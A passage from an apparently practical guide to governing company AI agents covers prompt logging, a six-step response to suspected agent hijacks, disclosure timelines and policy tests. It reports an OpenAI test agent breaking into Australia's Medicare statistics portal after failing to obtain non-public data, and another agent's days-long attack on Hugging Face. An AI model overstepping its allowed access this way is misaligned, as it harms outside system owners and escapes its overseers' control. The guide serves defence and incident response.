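Prompts can contain customer data, passwords pasted by mistake and remarks about colleagues. A company that logs every prompt builds a detailed record of how each employee works and a store of data that attackers would like to steal. Developers who feel watched may move their work to personal accounts, where the company has no logs.

OpenAI records its own staff's prompts but advises customers to leave prompt text out of the logs unless company policy explicitly allows storing it. The example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* has prompt logging turned off. Without the prompt, though, an investigator often can't tell whether the user asked for an action, such as deleting a branch, or the agent overreached.

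A reasonable compromise is to record full prompts for unattended jobs, which contain little personal information, but to leave prompts from developers' own sessions out of the ordinary log. A separate store keeps those prompts with known credentials removed, and two people must agree before anyone opens a session. The company should tell staff what it records, ban the use of prompts in performance reviews, and check what local employment and privacy law requires.

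It is harder to decide how long to keep the prompt text. Deleting it after 30 days would limit the intrusion on privacy, but OpenAI documented the Medicare breach described below up to 54 days after it happened, by which time the relevant text would have been gone. Keeping it for 90 days would have covered that case. The log without prompt text can be kept for a year or more with little effect on anyone's privacy.

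### Responding to a suspected hijack

The team should follow the same steps whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused the problem, because at first nobody will know which it was. An order to follow:

1. **Stop the session.** End the agent's session and disconnect the machine from the network, but don't delete it. Programs that the agent started can keep running after the session ends. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which covers sessions that OpenAI itself interrupts, warns that an action may have finished before the stop and that stopping doesn't undo it. It also advises against retrying the work automatically. Any employee should be able to stop a session without asking permission.
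2. **Revoke tokens and live logins.** Cover every credential the agent could have read, including any it apparently didn't use, and start with those that can publish releases. Do this from a different computer. Changing a password may not end sessions that are already open, which attackers can steal, as the FakeGit campaign did. Afterwards, try each old token to confirm that it fails, since Cline's attacker used one that the maintainers believed they had deleted.
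3. **Preserve the logs.** Suspend automatic deletion and copy the records from the agent, the proxy, the code host and the cloud provider. Save the issue, page or package that the agent read, because its author may remove it. OpenAI's alerts about stopped sessions don't amount to a full history, so the company needs its own records.
4. **Rebuild the machine.** Copy the disk for the investigators, then reinstall from a clean image. Don't restore the agent's settings, hooks, plugins or saved notes from the old machine, because any of them could restart the attack.
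5. **Inspect everything the agent published.** List its commits, comments, packages, messages and cache entries, along with any new keys, accounts or changes to permissions. Start from the moment the agent first read the suspect content, which may be days before the alert. Use the services' own logs for this and not the agent's summary.
6. **Notify those affected.** This includes customers who installed a bad release and the owners of any outside system that the agent entered.

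Revoking credentials comes before collecting evidence because an attacker with a working token can do more damage every minute, while most of the evidence will still be there an hour later. Notification is last on the list only because the earlier steps take minutes or hours, and it shouldn't wait for a complete inspection.

### Telling outsiders: the Medicare case

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information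 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review covering billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
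| 11 September | Staff open the email, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, at least partly because it was hard to detect. The next 29 days or more are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The Australian government also lost time. Its systems had missed the intrusion, and a minister admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

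The policy can set a deadline that doesn't depend on a finished investigation:

**If there is good reason to think that a company's agent entered or changed someone else's system without permission, the company tells the owner privately within 24 hours.**

The 24-hour deadline is a judgement, and a law or contract may require faster notice. The notice should give the times, the network addresses involved, what the agent is known to have done and what remains unclear, so that the recipient can check it against its own logs and rule out a hoax. It should go to a named security contact. If nobody confirms receipt the same day, the sender should phone, and if that fails, notify the national cyber security agency.

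Publication can reasonably wait until the owner has fixed the flaw, but the delay protects the owner only if they have already received private notice. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes a "Slow Track" in OpenAI's framework for publishing cases that affect outsiders.

### Testing whether the policy works

The sandbox tests described earlier check whether the limits on one machine work. The tests below check the rest of the policy, and a small team could run them every three months.

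| Test | Result that shows the policy works |
|---|---|
| Start an agent on an ordinary developer's laptop with its checks turned off | The agent refuses, or starts with the checks on |
| Put an invalid policy file on a spare machine | The security team gets an alert that day |
| Use an agent's token to push to the main branch and to edit the branch's rules | The code host rejects both |
| Stop the log export on one test machine | An alarm sounds within an hour |
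| Leave a fake credential where an agent might find it, and have a tester use it | Somebody investigates, and the team records how long that took |
| Announce a hijack drill on a test machine holding real but harmless tokens | The team revokes every token within an hour and lists everything the agent published |
| Email a realistic report to the company's own security inbox on a Friday evening | A person replies before Monday |
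| Compare the list of exceptions with the settings in use | No expired exception is still active |

Time to detection is the most useful figure, because the response can't start until somebody notices the incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI didn't notice its own agent's days-long attack on Hugging Face in July until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

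The tester should not tell the security team the date of the fake credential test. If the team takes two days to react, the company should assume that an attacker would have the same two days, and first shorten the lifetime or narrow the permissions of any token that could do serious harm in that time.
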